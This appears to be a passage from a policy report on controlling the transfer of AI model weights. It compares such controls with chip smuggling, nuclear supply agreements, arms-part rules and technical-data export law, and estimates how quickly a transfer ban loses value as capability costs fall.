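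Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales per seller, which gave about 700,000. These sellers are fairly easy to find because selling the chips is legal inside China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at anywhere from 10 to 80%.

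The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* says export controls ensured that sensitive items "were not diverted to parties of concern". But Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips equivalent to about 480,000 H100s were diverted in calendar year 2025 alone.

Smugglers also found a way to defeat counting. According to a news investigation cited in Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee, some smugglers who learned of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines.

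Still, missing hardware leaves evidence. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's records of the equipment at Megaspeed's sites covered about 86,000. The gap does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China, but it gave investigators something to ask about. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. Customs records can provide similar clues. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

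The bulk of AI hardware also makes it harder to smuggle. Anthropic once told the US government about smugglers who hid processors in a false pregnancy belly and packed graphics cards with live lobsters. Combs, in *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, points out that these were ordinary computer parts and that Nvidia's Blackwell system is about the size of a car.

Smugglers had to buy, hide and move each AI chip, and Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Even where export controls failed to stop the chips, they made computing power more expensive for Chinese buyers and probably limited how much those buyers got. By contrast, if a thief posts a model publicly, anyone can download it for free.

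### Plutonium, weapon parts and derivative models

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act sets the terms on which the United States shares nuclear material with other countries. The recipient needs American consent to pass the material on, enrich it or reprocess it (chemically separate the plutonium from used fuel). These rights also cover plutonium that forms in a reactor running on American fuel. If a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state tests a bomb, the United States has the right to demand the return of what it supplied and of the plutonium made from it.

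A distilled model is similar to that plutonium because it was made using the teacher model, even though it contains none of the teacher's weights. A developer that claims a say over distilled models is therefore asking for something that nuclear suppliers already have. However, nobody can reliably calculate how much of a student model's ability came from one particular teacher, whereas engineers can use a reactor's fuel and running time to calculate roughly how much plutonium it has produced.

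Nuclear suppliers have also had trouble with promises about how their exports would be used. Canada supplied India with the CIRUS research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test and called the explosion peaceful. Congress responded in 1978 by tightening the terms of section 123. A model licence that permits "research" or "internal use" without defining the term can lead to similar disputes over what is allowed.

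Arms exporters sometimes apply a much simpler test to products that contain their goods. On the day Switzerland refused the German and Danish requests, it decided to keep allowing exports of weapon parts to companies in Germany and Italy, even if the finished weapons might go to Ukraine. The Swiss Federal Council said it generally approved such exports if the Swiss parts made up less than half of the final product's value.

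A half-value test would work well for a fine-tuned model, which would stay under control because nearly all its value came from the original. It would work badly for an app in which the model was a minor feature, because the app would escape control and its users might then be able to extract the complete model. Someone who removed a Swiss part from a German weapon would get only one part.

### Technical data as a precedent

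Export law has for decades covered transfers that involve no physical goods. A company may need a licence to email a missile drawing to a foreign customer, as it would to ship the missile. The State Department's *End-use monitoring* regulation applies the Blue Lantern monitoring programme to technical data and services as well as weapons.

Officials can't monitor every email, so they rely largely on companies to police themselves. An exporter of controlled data generally has to keep records of its exports for five years. Large companies also limit which employees can open controlled files, and many report their own violations in the hope of a smaller penalty. Penalties for serious violations can be severe. In 2007 ITT, an American maker of night-vision equipment, pleaded guilty to illegally sending technical data abroad, including to China, and agreed to penalties of $100 million.

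This method would suit a developer that supplies weights to a bank, because both companies have compliance staff and a lot to lose. It works less well against small companies that may not exist in a year, and hardly at all against an individual with a portable disk. Officials must also use the records they collect. An audit of end-use checks by the Commerce Department OIG (2026) found that some documents were at risk of being lost and that the department did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable check.

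Technical data is also less useful to a thief than model weights. A company that steals the drawings for a jet engine still needs special alloys, precision machines and people who have built one before, and may need years to acquire them. Someone who steals a model's weights can rent the hardware to run it.

In this respect weights are closer to ordinary software, where export control has a poor record. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government investigated him for about three years for a possible export violation and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. In the meantime a publisher had printed PGP's source code as a book, which people could lawfully send abroad. The January 2025 rule on AI weights had a similar gap because it exempted published models.

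### Where digital controls are stronger

Hosting a model gives its supplier more power of recall and inspection than governments have over most weapons. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 worldwide within hours of the government's order in June 2026, whereas an arms supplier cannot switch off a rifle that reaches the wrong person. A host can also monitor use every day, while a Golden Sentry official may see a missile once a year. Hosting's weakness is identifying customers, as Anthropic's experience with resellers showed, and arms officials have the same problem. Disabling a model or monitoring its use also cannot recover answers that customers have already saved.

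A supplier that provides weights privately loses these advantages, unless the customer runs the model in protected hardware with expiring keys. Otherwise the customer is as independent of the supplier as a rifle's owner is, and can also copy the weights.

Private weights also cannot be gradually disabled by withdrawing support, as complex weapons can. Ukraine can repair much of its American equipment, but USAID OIG reports that it still lacks some parts, tools and training and depends on foreign depots for major repairs, especially to its Patriot air-defence and HIMARS rocket systems. Between April and June 2026, American and partner support returned 108 weapons and other systems to full working order. If the support stopped, more and more of this equipment would break down. A model on the bank's own machines needs no such support, and when weights are published, the developer has no customer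 to threaten with its withdrawal.

### How long a transfer ban stays useful

A ban on transferring an AI model loses its value sooner than controls on arms, nuclear material or chips, because other developers soon offer the same abilities for less. Plutonium-239, used in bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and a well-kept rifle can fire for decades. Chips age faster, although Epoch AI's smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025 include Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020.

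In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

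Suppose a harmful project would cost $100,000 to carry out with a newly released model, and a would-be attacker has $1,000. The cost has to fall 100-fold before the attacker can afford it. At a steady 13-fold a year, that takes

ln 100 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 1.8 years

The rate varies over time and between tests, however. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites separate estimates for two mathematics tests, 24.5-fold a year for MATH 500 and 3.23-fold for AIME 2024. At those two rates, the attacker would wait between about 1.4 and 3.9 years.

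These prices are for models that people can already use. If a restricted model is the only one with a certain ability, outsiders can't buy that ability until someone releases a model that matches it. The wait may be short, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on several measures. For general abilities, a ban on transferring a leading model probably loses most of its effect within a year or two. If the London bank had promised to keep its model secret for five years, it would spend much of that time protecting something that others could match for free.

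The ban might last longer for a specialised and dangerous skill. Developers of open models may leave the relevant material out of their training data, and test scores are an imperfect guide to what someone can do with a model in a laboratory. The restricted model does not become safer with time. If it can help someone make a dangerous virus in 2026, it will still be able to in 2036, when many other models may also have the skill.

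The value of the delay depends on which defences can be built in that time. Software companies can repair many of the flaws that a model like Claude Mythos can find in a year, and such repairs were the purpose of Project Glasswing. Developing vaccines and getting DNA suppliers to screen their orders could take much longer, so a ban on transferring one model might stop being useful before those defences were ready.
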